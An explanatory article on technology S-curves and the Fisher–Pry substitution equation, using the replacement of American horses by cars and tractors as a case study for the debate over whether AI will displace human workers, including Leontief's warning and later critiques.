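# Technology S-curves and the horse-to-car analogy as a model for AI replacing human workers

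## What an S-curve is and how the horse comparison works

The horse analogy is the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to human workers what engines did to working horses. The number of horses in the United States kept growing through most of the nineteenth century, even as steam engines and railways spread. Then cars and tractors arrived, and within about sixty years the country had lost almost nine in ten of its horses and mules. The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison with human labour in the early 1980s. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, by the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee, took it up again in 2015. *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026), a page from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, applies it to today's workers.

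People usually put the argument in one breath: tractors could do what horses did, so the horses went, and AI can do what people do, so people will go too. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, objects that this sounds like one step and is really several. Spelled out, with "incumbent" for whatever or whoever does a job now and "challenger" for the newer thing competing to do it, the argument runs:

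1. Machines that can do some of an incumbent's work improve steadily.
2. For a long time they are worse than the incumbent, or can do only a narrow part of its work, and the incumbent stays employed.
3. Past some point they are better and cheaper in nearly every role the incumbent has.
4. The incumbent's employment then collapses.
5. Human workers are an incumbent of this kind, and AI is their challenger.

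If all five premises hold, human employment will at some point collapse. Premise 2 makes this prediction hard to test, because we would expect a long run of steady employment whether or not a collapse was coming.

### Two curves that share a name

The early premises take their shape from a drawing that people call "the S-curve", and two quite different drawings go by that name.

A performance S-curve plots how good a technology is against time, or against the money and effort that firms put into it. The management consultant Richard Foster popularised the idea in 1986, and Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, summarise the reasoning. Early spending on a new technology brings little visible improvement, because most of it goes on learning, experiments and failures. If the technology is any good, that learning then helps each unit of effort bring larger gains. Eventually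 the design reaches physical or architectural limits and the curve flattens.

Gans and colleagues doubt that this shape is a fact of nature. The start is slow and the middle fast partly because firms choose to explore first and profit later, and firms can choose differently. They compare two electric car companies that bet on the same lithium-ion batteries. Better Place used the batteries roughly as they were and built stations where drivers could swap a flat one for a charged one. Tesla began with a luxury car whose buyers cared little about price, and kept developing the battery. Better Place went into liquidation in 2013, while battery costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. So the "steadily" in premise 1 depends partly on someone continuing to pay for improvement.

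An adoption S-curve plots the share of a job that the new technology does. The share starts near zero, rises slowly and then quickly, and levels off near full replacement.

The standard picture of one technology overtaking another is a graph of performance over time. The incumbent is a mature technology with little left to gain, so its line is high and nearly flat. The challenger starts well below it, improves slowly at first and then faster, crosses the incumbent's line once, and levels off somewhere above it. The crossing shows when the challenger begins to perform better, which is not necessarily when it replaces the incumbent.

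Adoption can lag years behind the point where the new technology outperforms the old, since owners keep old equipment until it wears out. It can also come before that point if the new technology is cheap and some buyers don't need the best. A technology's share also depends on whether it is measured among new purchases or everything in use. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) estimates that cars made up half of new American road vehicles in 1914 but half of those in use only in 1917. In arguments about AI, a chart of test scores shows performance and a chart of the proportion of firms using AI shows adoption, but neither shows the effect on jobs.

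### The Fisher–Pry equation

Adoption curves have a standard formula. J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry, working at General Electric around 1970, proposed that when a new technology replaces an old one,

f/(1−f) = exp(αt + β)

Here f is the new technology's share, 1−f is the old one's, and t is time, usually in years. The constant α sets the speed of the replacement, and β shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. "exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

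The left-hand side is the ratio of new to old. At a 10% share there is one unit of the new for every nine of the old. What the equation asserts is that this ratio grows by the same percentage every year. If α is 0.22, the ratio grows by about 25% a year, and the replacement goes like this:

| Challenger's share (f) | New to old, f/(1−f) | Natural log of that ratio | Years since 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
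| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 31 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 42 |

Taking logarithms turns growth by a constant percentage into growth by a constant amount. The logged equation is ln(f/(1−f)) = αt + β, a straight line with slope α. The table also shows why the climb from 1% to 10% takes about as long as the climb from 10% to 50%. The first multiplies the ratio f/(1−f) by eleven, from 1/99 to 1/9, and the second multiplies it by nine, from 1/9 to 1. If the ratio grows 25% a year, these climbs take about eleven and ten years. The newcomer gains nine percentage points in the first period and forty in the second, so its growth seems to speed up sharply even though α has not changed.

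The same equation gives the rate at which the share rises at any moment, αf(1−f) a year. With α at 0.22, the share rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year when it is at 1%, and by 5.5 points a year when it is at 50%. Growth then slows because less of the old technology remains to replace.

Fisher and Pry measured a replacement by its "takeover time", the years it takes to go from 10% to 90%, which is about 4.4 divided by α. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reproduces Fisher and Pry's list of 17 cases. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber, and a little over eight years for detergent replacing soap in Japan. When the cases are rescaled by their takeover times, all 17 fall close to a single line, with rubber the main outlier because of the Second World War.

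The 10% and 90% marks are a convention. Levinson's 2026 note *The ‘b’s’ Knees* compares several rules for dating the "rapid growth" phase and shows that each amounts to picking a different pair of percentages. One common rule, based on where the curve's slope is changing fastest, picks roughly 21% and 79%. On the curve in the table, rapid growth lasts twenty years by the 10-to-90 rule and twelve by the other. Claims about whether a technology has "taken off" can therefore disagree only because they use different rules.

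Two limits of the equation matter for the horse argument. First, Fisher and Pry assumed that once a replacement has gone a few percent of the way, it runs to completion. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978), in the summary volume of the same study, had to loosen this assumption for energy, where coal, oil and gas compete at once and each source peaks at 60% to 70% of the market before the next one takes share from it. Second, the equation doesn't supply α in advance, so forecasters estimate it from data after the replacement has begun.

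The other limit is that f measures market share rather than the number of jobs. If a challenger takes half of a market while the market grows fourfold, the incumbent's share halves but its output doubles. The incumbent's output starts to shrink when α times f exceeds the growth rate of the whole market. With α at 0.22 and a market growing 4% a year, the incumbent keeps growing until the challenger holds about 18%. Similarly, if the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) fell from 60% to 40% while national income doubled, total pay would still rise by a third.

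### The economic vocabulary

A *substitute* takes over a task, as when a dishwasher replaces the person who washes up. A *complement* makes the remaining tasks worth more, as a good oven does for a cook. The same machine can be both. Railways took long-distance haulage from horses but created a great deal of local carting to and from the stations. A *general substitute* can take over nearly all of the incumbent's roles, including newly created ones, so new work of this kind doesn't make up for what the incumbent loses.

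People often misuse the term *perfect substitute*, which means something that replaces another thing at the same rate in every use. Two five-pound notes are a perfect substitute for a ten-pound note because they are worth the same in every shop. According to *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025), an AI system that does the work of ten software engineers is a perfect substitute for human workers only if it also does the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. An AI that matched a thousand engineers but only two economists would outperform people at both jobs without being a perfect substitute. Economists measure the degree of substitution with an elasticity, which is infinite for perfect substitutes. For workers with and without degrees it is slightly under 2, so when one group's relative wage rises by 1%, employers hire about 2% fewer of that group relative to the other.

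*Marginal product* is the extra output from one more worker, horse or machine. A second cook in a small restaurant kitchen adds a lot of meals, but a sixth adds few because the kitchen is crowded. In standard theory marginal product sets pay, since an employer who paid the sixth cook more than the extra meals bring in would lose money on that cook.

*Comparative advantage* means being relatively better at one task than another, even when a rival is better at both. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still gains by hiring one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a farm with a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). The tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles.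 The tractor is better at both, but it gives up ten ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only five. Having the horse plough an acre therefore frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles.

Whether the farmer keeps the horse also depends on the *upkeep threshold*, the value that a worker or horse must produce to cover the cost of keeping it. If ten ton-miles of haulage sell for less than a day's feed, the farmer is better off without the horse, despite its comparative advantage. For people, this threshold is the subsistence wage, the least a person can live on.

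The *lump-of-labour fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to be done, so that every job a machine does is a job lost. English canals are a counterexample. A horse towing a barge could move about fifty times what it could pull in a cart, and some observers predicted that transport would need far fewer horses. Instead, cheap transport brought far more freight, and the country's demand for horses held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that, based on that sort of record, someone in the early 1900s could have accused worriers of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". A World Economic Forum article (2015) made a similar comparison using comparative advantage. It took economists' assurance that most workers will still have useful tasks, replaced "workers" with "horses", and noted how much demand for horses had since fallen.

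### Who accepts which premise

People who think workers could be replaced as horses were accept all five premises, though they generally treat the third as conditional. The LessWrong essay, for example, concludes that if true artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment.

Critics of the analogy mostly accept its account of horses but reject premise 5, that human workers are the same kind of incumbent. Tabarrok argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies enormously by task, and that people, unlike horses, can use new tools and own the machines. Albrecht focuses on premise 4. He grants that a perfect substitute with any cost advantage would displace people, but denies that losing many tasks, or even whole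 sectors, amounts to a collapse, because customers spend the money they save on other things, which people may help produce. Brynjolfsson and McAfee take a middle position. They list ways people differ from horses, including the right to vote, but still consider a long-run decline of human labour a real possibility.

The people who expect replacement to take decades object to the word "then" in premise 4. The best-known statement of this objection is *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper and book project by the computer scientist Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It separates invention, which creates a new capability, from innovation, which turns it into useful products, and diffusion, which spreads those products through society. A review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell gives an example: training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and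 getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In the Fisher–Pry equation, the objection is a claim about α, and it is compatible with either answer to where the curve ends. On that question, Narayanan's forecast for labour is that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

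## How engines replaced horses in the United States

Narayanan's forecast for labour, that everything will change and yet mostly stay the same, would have been right about American horses in 1840. Over the next sixty years, canals, railways and steam engines changed the work that horses did, but Americans kept finding uses for more of them. *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) bulletin, gives census counts of 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 24.0 million in 1900, about five and a half times as many. The count rose partly because the 1840 figure covers only farm animals, while the 1900 figure also includes those in towns and mines. On farms alone, the number grew about fivefold, to 21.6 million, according to the census series in USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*.

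### More steam, more horses

Railways wiped out horse jobs wherever the two competed directly. In early 1830, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened between the two cities that year, and by 1833 only one coach remained. In 1831, the owner of an English coach service described what was coming as "annihilation."

That was right about coaches but wrong about horses. Locomotives can't leave their rails, so horses still had to carry passengers and freight to and from stations. This short-distance "feeder" work grew with the railways. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, although the country's total number of horses per person fell as people moved to towns. Canals had added work for horses more directly, since horses towed the barges.

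In the United States, too, steam engines at first created work for horses. This is the central argument of the historian Ann Norton Greene's *Horses at Work*. According to a review in The Wilson Quarterly (2009), she argues that steam engines were central to the industrial revolution but could hardly move about, so they needed millions of horses alongside them. The University of Pennsylvania's description of the book adds that machinery widened the range of jobs that called for horsepower. The American Museum of Natural History's *Heyday of the Horse* gives the example of the steam fire engine, which used steam to pump water but needed horses to pull it to the fire. Horses pulled Philadelphia's streetcars from 1858 until about 1897, when electric trolleys replaced them, according to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, so horses had lost one large urban job before cars became important.

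Most of the growth in horse numbers was on farms, though, not in these new jobs. In 1900 there were 18.3 million horses on farms and 2.9 million off them, so carting and street work occupied only about one horse in seven. American farmers also kept adding cropland until 1920. The Philadelphia Society for Promoting Agriculture argues that western settlement can't explain the growth because the vast majority of horses lived east of the Mississippi. But according to the state figures in the USDA bulletin, fewer than half of the country's farm horses were east of the river by January 1920. The Society also reports that there was one horse for every five people in 1860 and one for every three in 1910, so horse numbers grew faster than the human population while steam power spread.

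### Cars take the roads, 1900 to 1930

The United States had four motor vehicles in use in 1895, 8,000 in 1900 and almost half a million in 1910. Nakicenovic treats cars and non-farm horses and mules as competitors in a single market, road transport. He estimates that cars had 1% of that market shortly after 1900 and 50% in 1917. He dates the end of the replacement to 1930, when there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million non-farm horses and mules.

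He counted animals in place of carriages and wagons because good records of horse-drawn vehicles don't exist. This rough measure overstates the number of vehicles, since many wagons took two or more horses and some horses only carried riders. He also left trucks and buses out of the car count, though they must have replaced some wagons.

His dates are enough to pin down a Fisher–Pry curve. Suppose cars had 1% of the market in 1901 and 50% in 1917. The logarithm of the new-to-old ratio then climbs from −ln 99, which is about −4.6, to zero in sixteen years. Dividing 4.6 by 16 gives α ≈ 0.287, or roughly 0.29 a year, which means that the ratio of cars to horses grew by about a third every year. The whole curve is

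ln(f/(1−f)) = 0.287 × (year − 1917)

For 1925, the right-hand side of the equation is 2.3, which means about ten cars per horse, or a 91% share for cars. For 1930, it is 3.7, which means about 42 cars per horse, or a 98% share. These results can be checked against the counts of cars and horses.

| Year | Horses off farms | Motor vehicles | Vehicles' share | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
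| 1900 | 2.9 million | 8,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 1905 | 3.3 million | under 80,000 | about 2% | 3% |
| 1910 | 3.2 million | almost 0.5 million | about 13% | 12% |
| 1925 | 0.38 million | over 10 million | over 96% | 91% |
| 1930 | 0.3 million | 23 million | 99% | 98% |

The 1905 and 1930 horse figures include mules. The 1925 figure is a government estimate that appears in *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), an economic history of the farm tractor. The vehicle figure beside it is from 1922, so the true share was higher still. Nakicenovic drew his dates from much the same counts, so the comparison isn't an independent test. It does show that two numbers describe most of a thirty-year replacement fairly well. The fit is worst near the end, when horses disappeared faster than the curve predicts. Nakicenovic also notes that his data stray furthest from the curve at that stage.

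The curve also implies that the number of horses should have started to fall in 1911. Nakicenovic puts the growth of all road vehicles, horse-drawn and motor, at 4.2% a year, so horses should decline once they lose share faster than that. They lose share at a rate of α times f, which, with α at 0.287, passes 4.2% when the car share reaches about 15%, as it does on the curve in 1911. The number of horses off farms rose from 2.9 million in 1900 to 3.2 million in 1910, then fell to 1.7 million by 1920.

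Cars then spread quickly, partly because little else had to change first. Early American cars were much like buggies with engines, with large spoked wheels, wooden bodies and enough clearance for dirt roads. Only 8% of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, and only about half did in the 1940s, well after cars had replaced horses. A car could do a carriage's job on the same roads, and it covered 35 miles or more in a day, compared with ten to twenty for a horse-drawn vehicle.

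### What early tractors could not do

Farms kept their animals longer. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose until 1918, when it peaked at 26.7 million. By then cars already outnumbered horses on the roads.

Gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902, but *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) cites government estimates that only about 1,000 were in use in 1910. Manufacturers had modelled them on steam ploughing engines, and the first ones weighed between 20,000 and 30,000 pounds. They could plough, break up ploughed soil, and drive a threshing machine by a belt while standing still. They could not cultivate growing corn, which means weeding between the rows several times a season, and they could not power a machine they were towing.

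Ford's Fordson, introduced in 1917, was the first small tractor to sell in large numbers. By then, tractors weighed 2,000 to 6,000 pounds and cost under $1,000. In January 1922, Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395. By the early 1920s it made up about three quarters of American tractor sales, but it sat too low to pass over rows of corn or cotton.

*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) draws on a 1922 study that measured this limitation. A tractor of the Fordson type could do 77% of the field operations in growing common grains, but only 38% in row crops. According to the study, the jobs the tractor couldn't do in corn needed four to six horses, and five or six horses could work the entire farm, so a farmer who bought a tractor could sell one horse, or possibly none.

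Around 1919, International Harvester, a farm-machinery company, began trying to build a single tractor that could do every field job. Its executives voted to stop funding the project in 1921, but it survived on money the company's president had set aside. The company built 214 prototypes of the resulting tractor, the Farmall, in 1924 and began selling it commercially in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground, and farmers could adjust the spacing of its wheels to fit their rows. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that carried the engine's power to a machine behind it. John Deere brought out its own version in 1928, and Allis-Chalmers followed in 1930.

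Smaller improvements then let tractors take over the horse's remaining jobs one at a time. Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tyres in 1932, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. Tyres let a tractor haul loads and move between distant fields, work that horses had still been doing, and in some uses raised its pulling efficiency by as much as half. Air filters also mattered. The engineer Roy Bainer, who had farmed with early tractors, recalled that without good filters they lost power and needed a valve job within a year. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s, about 25 years after the Fordson.

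### Thirty years of both

Olmstead and Rhode convert tractors and work animals into a common unit, the pulling power available on American farms.

| Year | Animal horsepower | Tractor horsepower | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 million | 2.5 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 million | 11.0 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 million | 25.0 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 million | 54.9 million | 88% |
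| 1960 | 3.0 million | 86.3 million | 97% |

A Fisher–Pry line through the first and last rows has an α of about 0.14, half the value for cars, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 32 years instead of 15. The points also follow a straight line less closely. The logarithm of the ratio rises by 1.7 in the 1920s but only by 1.0 in the 1930s, when the Depression held back tractor sales.

The growth in tractors' share of farm power exaggerates the decline of work animals. Between 1920 and 1940, that share rose from 11% to 65%, but animal power fell by only about a third because farmers were using much more power in total. The number of animals fell 44% over the same two decades, according to USDA figures from the late 1950s.

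For much of this time, tractors worked on the same farms as horses and mules. In 1940 about 23% of American farms had a tractor, and four in five of those also kept horses or mules. Only 4.5% of all farms had just a tractor, while 53% had just animals. The remaining quarter or so had neither, and Olmstead and Rhode think many of these hired a contractor with a tractor when they needed one. By 1954, 38% of farms had just a tractor and 17% had just animals.

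A 1915 sales booklet from International Harvester assured farmers that they would always need some horses for the light jobs. For the next quarter of a century that looked correct, since many farms needed tractors for ploughing and horses for cultivating and hauling.

### Cheap horses and cheap feed

Another reason for the long overlap, which makes the record harder to interpret, is that the tractor seems to have had no great advantage until quite late. To explain the slow spread of tractors, economic historians used the costs of each method to calculate how many acres a farm needed before a tractor paid, and they mostly found small differences in cost.

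Olmstead and Rhode object that these studies treated the prices of horses and feed as given, when the tractor was pushing both down. The horses alive in 1920 would be around for years whether or not anyone wanted them, so when demand weakened, their price fell until farmers were willing to keep using them. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915.

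Feed also became cheaper. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year, and farm animals ate the output of about 22% of all the cropland that Americans harvested between 1880 and 1920. Replacing horses freed land for other crops, and tractors also raised output, so crop prices fell. Hay lost about half its price between 1910 and 1930. Tractors therefore made horses cheaper to buy and to keep. A farmer who compared the two in 1928 found their costs close because the price of horses had already adjusted to tractors.

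The effect also spread to regions with few tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had halved since 1920. Horses that northern farms and cities no longer wanted were competing with tractors in the South. In California, Caterpillar tractor dealers shipped trade-in horses to southern buyers to get them off the local market.

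Olmstead and Rhode look beyond these prices to who was still investing in horses. A breeder has to decide whether a grown horse will sell for more than it costs to raise a colt to the age of three. They express this as a ratio of price to cost and call it "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which financial economists use for companies and which divides the market value of an asset by the cost of producing a new one. They estimate the costs from a 1912 government survey of colt rearing and update them with later prices for grain, hay, labour and land.

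The ratio and the breeding rate both fell steeply in the early 1920s. In their regressions, a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduces the number of colts relative to all horses by about 7% to 9%. Registrations of stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) also fell. In six important breeding states, they peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s they were typically below a third of their level a decade earlier. By 1931, the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year that the country needed to maintain its stock.

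The average age of the existing animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half in 1935. Few were slaughtered, at least early on. Federally inspected plants slaughtered about 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode partly attribute this to farmers' attachment to their animals.

By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power farmers added each year. Yet in 1925 American farms still had 22 million horses and mules, about five sixths of the peak. Investment in farm power had mostly shifted away from horses about fifteen years before tractors supplied two thirds of that power. Neither the number of animals nor cost comparisons alone would have revealed this shift.

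This seems to be the strongest part of the paper, since it rests on what breeders did rather than on estimates of a tractor's value. Cost studies had trouble finding the tractor's advantage, but it was large in the end. Steckel and White estimate that US national product in 1954 would have been 8% smaller if farmers had still been using the power technology of 1910. Their figure includes combine harvesters and mechanical pickers as well as tractors.

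### Were farmers slow?

None of this settles what determined how fast tractors replaced horses. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) argue that adoption was not delayed. Their model leaves out the "frictions" that economists often blame for slow adoption, such as farmers being unable to get credit or not knowing about the machine. Farmers in the model can rent any input, know all the prices and maximise profit every year. The model uses actual wages, prices, interest rates and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960 to predict how many tractors and horses farmers would use.

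Manuelli and Seshadri's model reproduces the S-shaped growth in tractors well. In the model, tractors spread mainly because they improved and because labour became expensive. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the price of an average tractor hardly changed. Farm wages were flat until 1930, halved in the early 1930s, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses take a lot of labour to feed and look after as well as to drive. By the USDA's count, farmers spent 792 million hours caring for them in 1944. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors than there were in the late 1950s. With quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade.

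They also test Olmstead and Rhode's idea by fixing the price of horses at its 1910 level. This hardly changes the number of tractors, because buying the horse was a small part of the cost of using one. The result counts against the claim that cheap horses delayed the tractor, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Olmstead and Rhode's account also involves feed, which the model counts separately as an operating cost. The test also has no bearing on the finding about breeders. In addition, the model predicts a much steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than actually occurred.

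The two papers disagree less about the role of tractor quality than they seem to. In Olmstead and Rhode's regressions across states, larger farms account for about 8% of the spread of tractors between 1920 and 1960, and the fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages accounts for another 22%. Most of the rest appears as an effect of time alone, which Olmstead and Rhode interpret largely as the result of better machines and better information.

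Gross more basically objects that Manuelli and Seshadri treat tractor quality as a single number rising over time. In the 1920s, a tractor's quality depended on what the farmer grew. The Fordson worked well on wheat farms, but on corn farms it could not replace the horses "at any price", so no change in wages or tractor prices would have mattered much there.

He tests this with census data on 1,059 Midwestern counties. If the machine's limits determined adoption, tractors should have reached wheat country first and corn country only after the Farmall. From 1925 to 1930, each extra percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4-point rise in the share of farms with tractors, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and corn counties caught up. The result holds when he controls for farm size, debt, New Deal relief payments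 and distance from dealers. Farmers also reported the age of their newest tractor in the 1940 census. These tractors tended to date from before 1930 in wheat counties and from after 1935 in corn counties.

Gross estimates that if tractors had suited corn as well as wheat from the start, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one by 1930. The smooth national curve therefore combines several replacements that started at different dates, as machines became able to do each kind of work.

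The two explanations are more compatible than the criticism implies, because each is strongest for a different period. Until about 1940, adoption depended mainly on whether a tractor could do the job at all, and Gross's county evidence is hard to explain any other way. After 1940 the basic design was settled and wages were climbing fast, so Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation is strongest for those years. Gross himself cites wartime labour shortages as one reason the remaining Midwestern counties caught up in the 1940s.

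Fewer than 5% of farms in the South's sharecropping states had a tractor in 1940. Gross reviews research showing that cotton growers there had no machine to pick the crop, so they secured pickers by taking on tenants and sharecroppers for the whole year. With those workers already on the farm, growers had little to gain from a tractor that saved labour in the spring. In Texas and Oklahoma, where growers could hire migrant pickers at harvest time, tractors spread about as fast as in much of the rest of the country. The way people organised work could therefore delay the adoption of even a capable machine.

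### What was left for horses

By the 1959 census there were just under 3 million horses and mules on American farms, 89% below the 1918 peak. A USDA report from around then found that about two fifths of the remaining work animals were in the South Atlantic and East South Central states, and that farmers used most of them very little.

The number of horses has since risen well above its low point around 1960, though estimates differ. A USDA survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines at the start of 1999, while *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) puts the total at ten million. Almost all of the animals in the 1999 survey were for recreation. Nakicenovic finds that replaced technologies often end up in recreational use, and gives wood fires, sailing ships and open-topped cars as other examples. Horses are still used where the customer wants a horse, as in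 racing and pleasure riding.

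## The case that workers could go the way of horses

Wassily Leontief, born in 1906 when the number of American horses was still growing, asked in his seventies whether computers would do to workers what engines had done to horses. He had won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input–output analysis, which traces what each industry uses to make its products. He came to the comparison partly through a complaint about statistics.

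### Leontief's warning

Economists usually measure labour productivity by dividing output by the number of workers or the hours they work. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, did the same calculation for farm horses. As farmers replaced horses with tractors, dividing the harvest by the number of each made horses look more productive and tractors less so. Olmstead and Rhode's horsepower figures imply that if American harvests had stayed the same between 1920 and 1960, output per unit of animal power would have risen sevenfold, while output per unit of tractor power would have fallen by 97%.

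The paradox arises because productivity is usually measured as average output per horse. A farmer deciding whether to keep a horse considers its marginal product and what a tractor could do for the same money. Leontief saw the same pattern in telephone exchanges. Handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand operators around 1950 and a few dozen by 1979. By the usual measure, the operators' productivity would approach infinity as their number fell to zero. Output per worker can therefore rise while employers need fewer workers.

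Leontief thought that for most of the industrial era, workers had absorbed the effect of machines by working shorter hours. The average week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which he regarded as a benign, "voluntary" form of technological unemployment. The week then stopped shrinking and was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Machines kept improving, so he expected involuntary unemployment to follow. He doubted that investment could prevent it, because each new job needed more and more equipment. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty men per shift.

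He put the case more strongly in a 1982 *Scientific American* essay, which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. Machines had previously replaced muscle, he wrote, and were now taking over the functions of the nervous system in both services and factories. He also pointed to "a chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. He warned that if machines suddenly provided everything, people without wages "would starve in Paradise" unless governments found another way to pay them.

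His model of a good outcome was a mechanised Iowa farm, where the family worked far fewer hours than farmers had fifty years earlier but lived better on the income from its machinery. Conversable Economist objects that this family was an exception, since about nine in ten of its neighbours had left farming over the same period.

The best-known version of the analogy is Leontief's chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. Leontief claimed that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so the role of people in production would shrink as the role of horses had. He thought displaced workers, even after retraining, were no more certain to find other jobs than horses were after losing their work in transport and farming. He argued that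 accepting lower pay would only delay their replacement, just as cutting horses' oats could postpone the switch to tractors only for a while, because tractors kept improving and rations could fall only so far.

Leontief agreed that service industries were hiring, but he thought their growth was hiding the displacement of workers. He argued that this growth would have to slow once services made up 60%, 70% or even 90% of output, and that computers were replacing mental work there even faster than in the old industries. He made an exception for creative imagination, though he thought only a few people's imagination had much market value. He also noted that people, unlike horses, can vote.

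### What happened after 1983

US unemployment rose from an annual average of 5.8% in 1979 to 9.7% in 1982, then fell to 5.3% by 1989, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* In November 2026 the rate was 4.0%, and 59.3% of people aged 16 and over had a job, according to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

Leontief's prediction was more accurate for pay, at least for a while. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the median weekly earnings of full-time workers in constant 1982–84 dollars. They fell from $332 in 1979 to $314 in 1983 and did not pass the 1979 level until 2000. By 2025 they had reached $374, a rise of 13% in 46 years. Real pay has recently slipped again. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports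 that hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7%. One such year is weak evidence about the effect of machines, since inflation has many causes.

Leontief was wrong about the trend in unemployment, and his fear of falling wages looked plausible for about two decades before it turned out to be mistaken. According to Conversable Economist, the inequality he warned of did grow. His formal modelling was more cautious than his essays. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, Leontief and Duchin (1986) concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition was smooth.

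*Learning (more) from horse employment history* offers one defense of him, arguing that a forecast can get the date wrong and the mechanism right. People repeatedly predicted the end of the horse and were wrong, because canals and railways each took over only part of what horses did. The prediction came true once engines became a general substitute. By this reasoning, the computers of the 1980s took over only part of what office workers did, roughly as locomotives had with horses.

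The reply is sound, because if no general substitute for workers had arrived yet, four decades of healthy employment figures can't show what would happen once one did. But people could have defended the forecast this way in any year, so the reply gives no reason to expect the collapse soon.

### False comfort in 1900

Brynjolfsson and McAfee use their "lump of equine labor fallacy" to challenge people who take comfort from the long record of human employment. In 1900, horses had a good record too, in both the United States and England. The number of horses per person in England had held steady or risen for most of the previous 600 years. An economist who extrapolated from either country's record would have been badly wrong within a few decades.

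Brynjolfsson and McAfee also point out that people's demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, yet this did almost nothing for horses. They accept that human wants keep growing, which economists cite as a reason there will always be more work to do. But rejecting the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, doesn't settle whether people or machines will do the additional work.

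This undermines a popular argument for optimism but does not show that the pessimists are right. Someone who made the same argument about horses in 1840 would have waited almost eighty years for their numbers to peak. Applying the case to the present requires evidence that AI is becoming a general substitute for human workers, which its recent advocates try to provide.

### Andy Jones and the 30,000 questions

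Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argues in his essay "Horses" that steady technical progress can produce a sudden replacement. He gave it as a short talk in the summer of 2025 and published it that December. He says that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and that horses were unaffected for most of that time until nearly all of them disappeared in a couple of decades.

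Jones's next example is chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result. He says that chess programs gained about 50 points a year for forty years. Around 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and about ten years later could expect to lose 90%.

The Elo formula shows why steady gains have this effect. If E is the program's expected share of the points against a given player, then

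E/(1−E) = 10^(rating gap/400)

This has the same form as the Fisher–Pry model, with share of game points in place of market share. A gain of 50 rating points a year corresponds to an α of about 0.29, which happens to match the figure for cars replacing horses on American roads. The program's expected share then goes from 10% to 90% in about fifteen years, somewhat slower than Jones's figure of ten years. For decades before that, the program improves but still loses almost every game.

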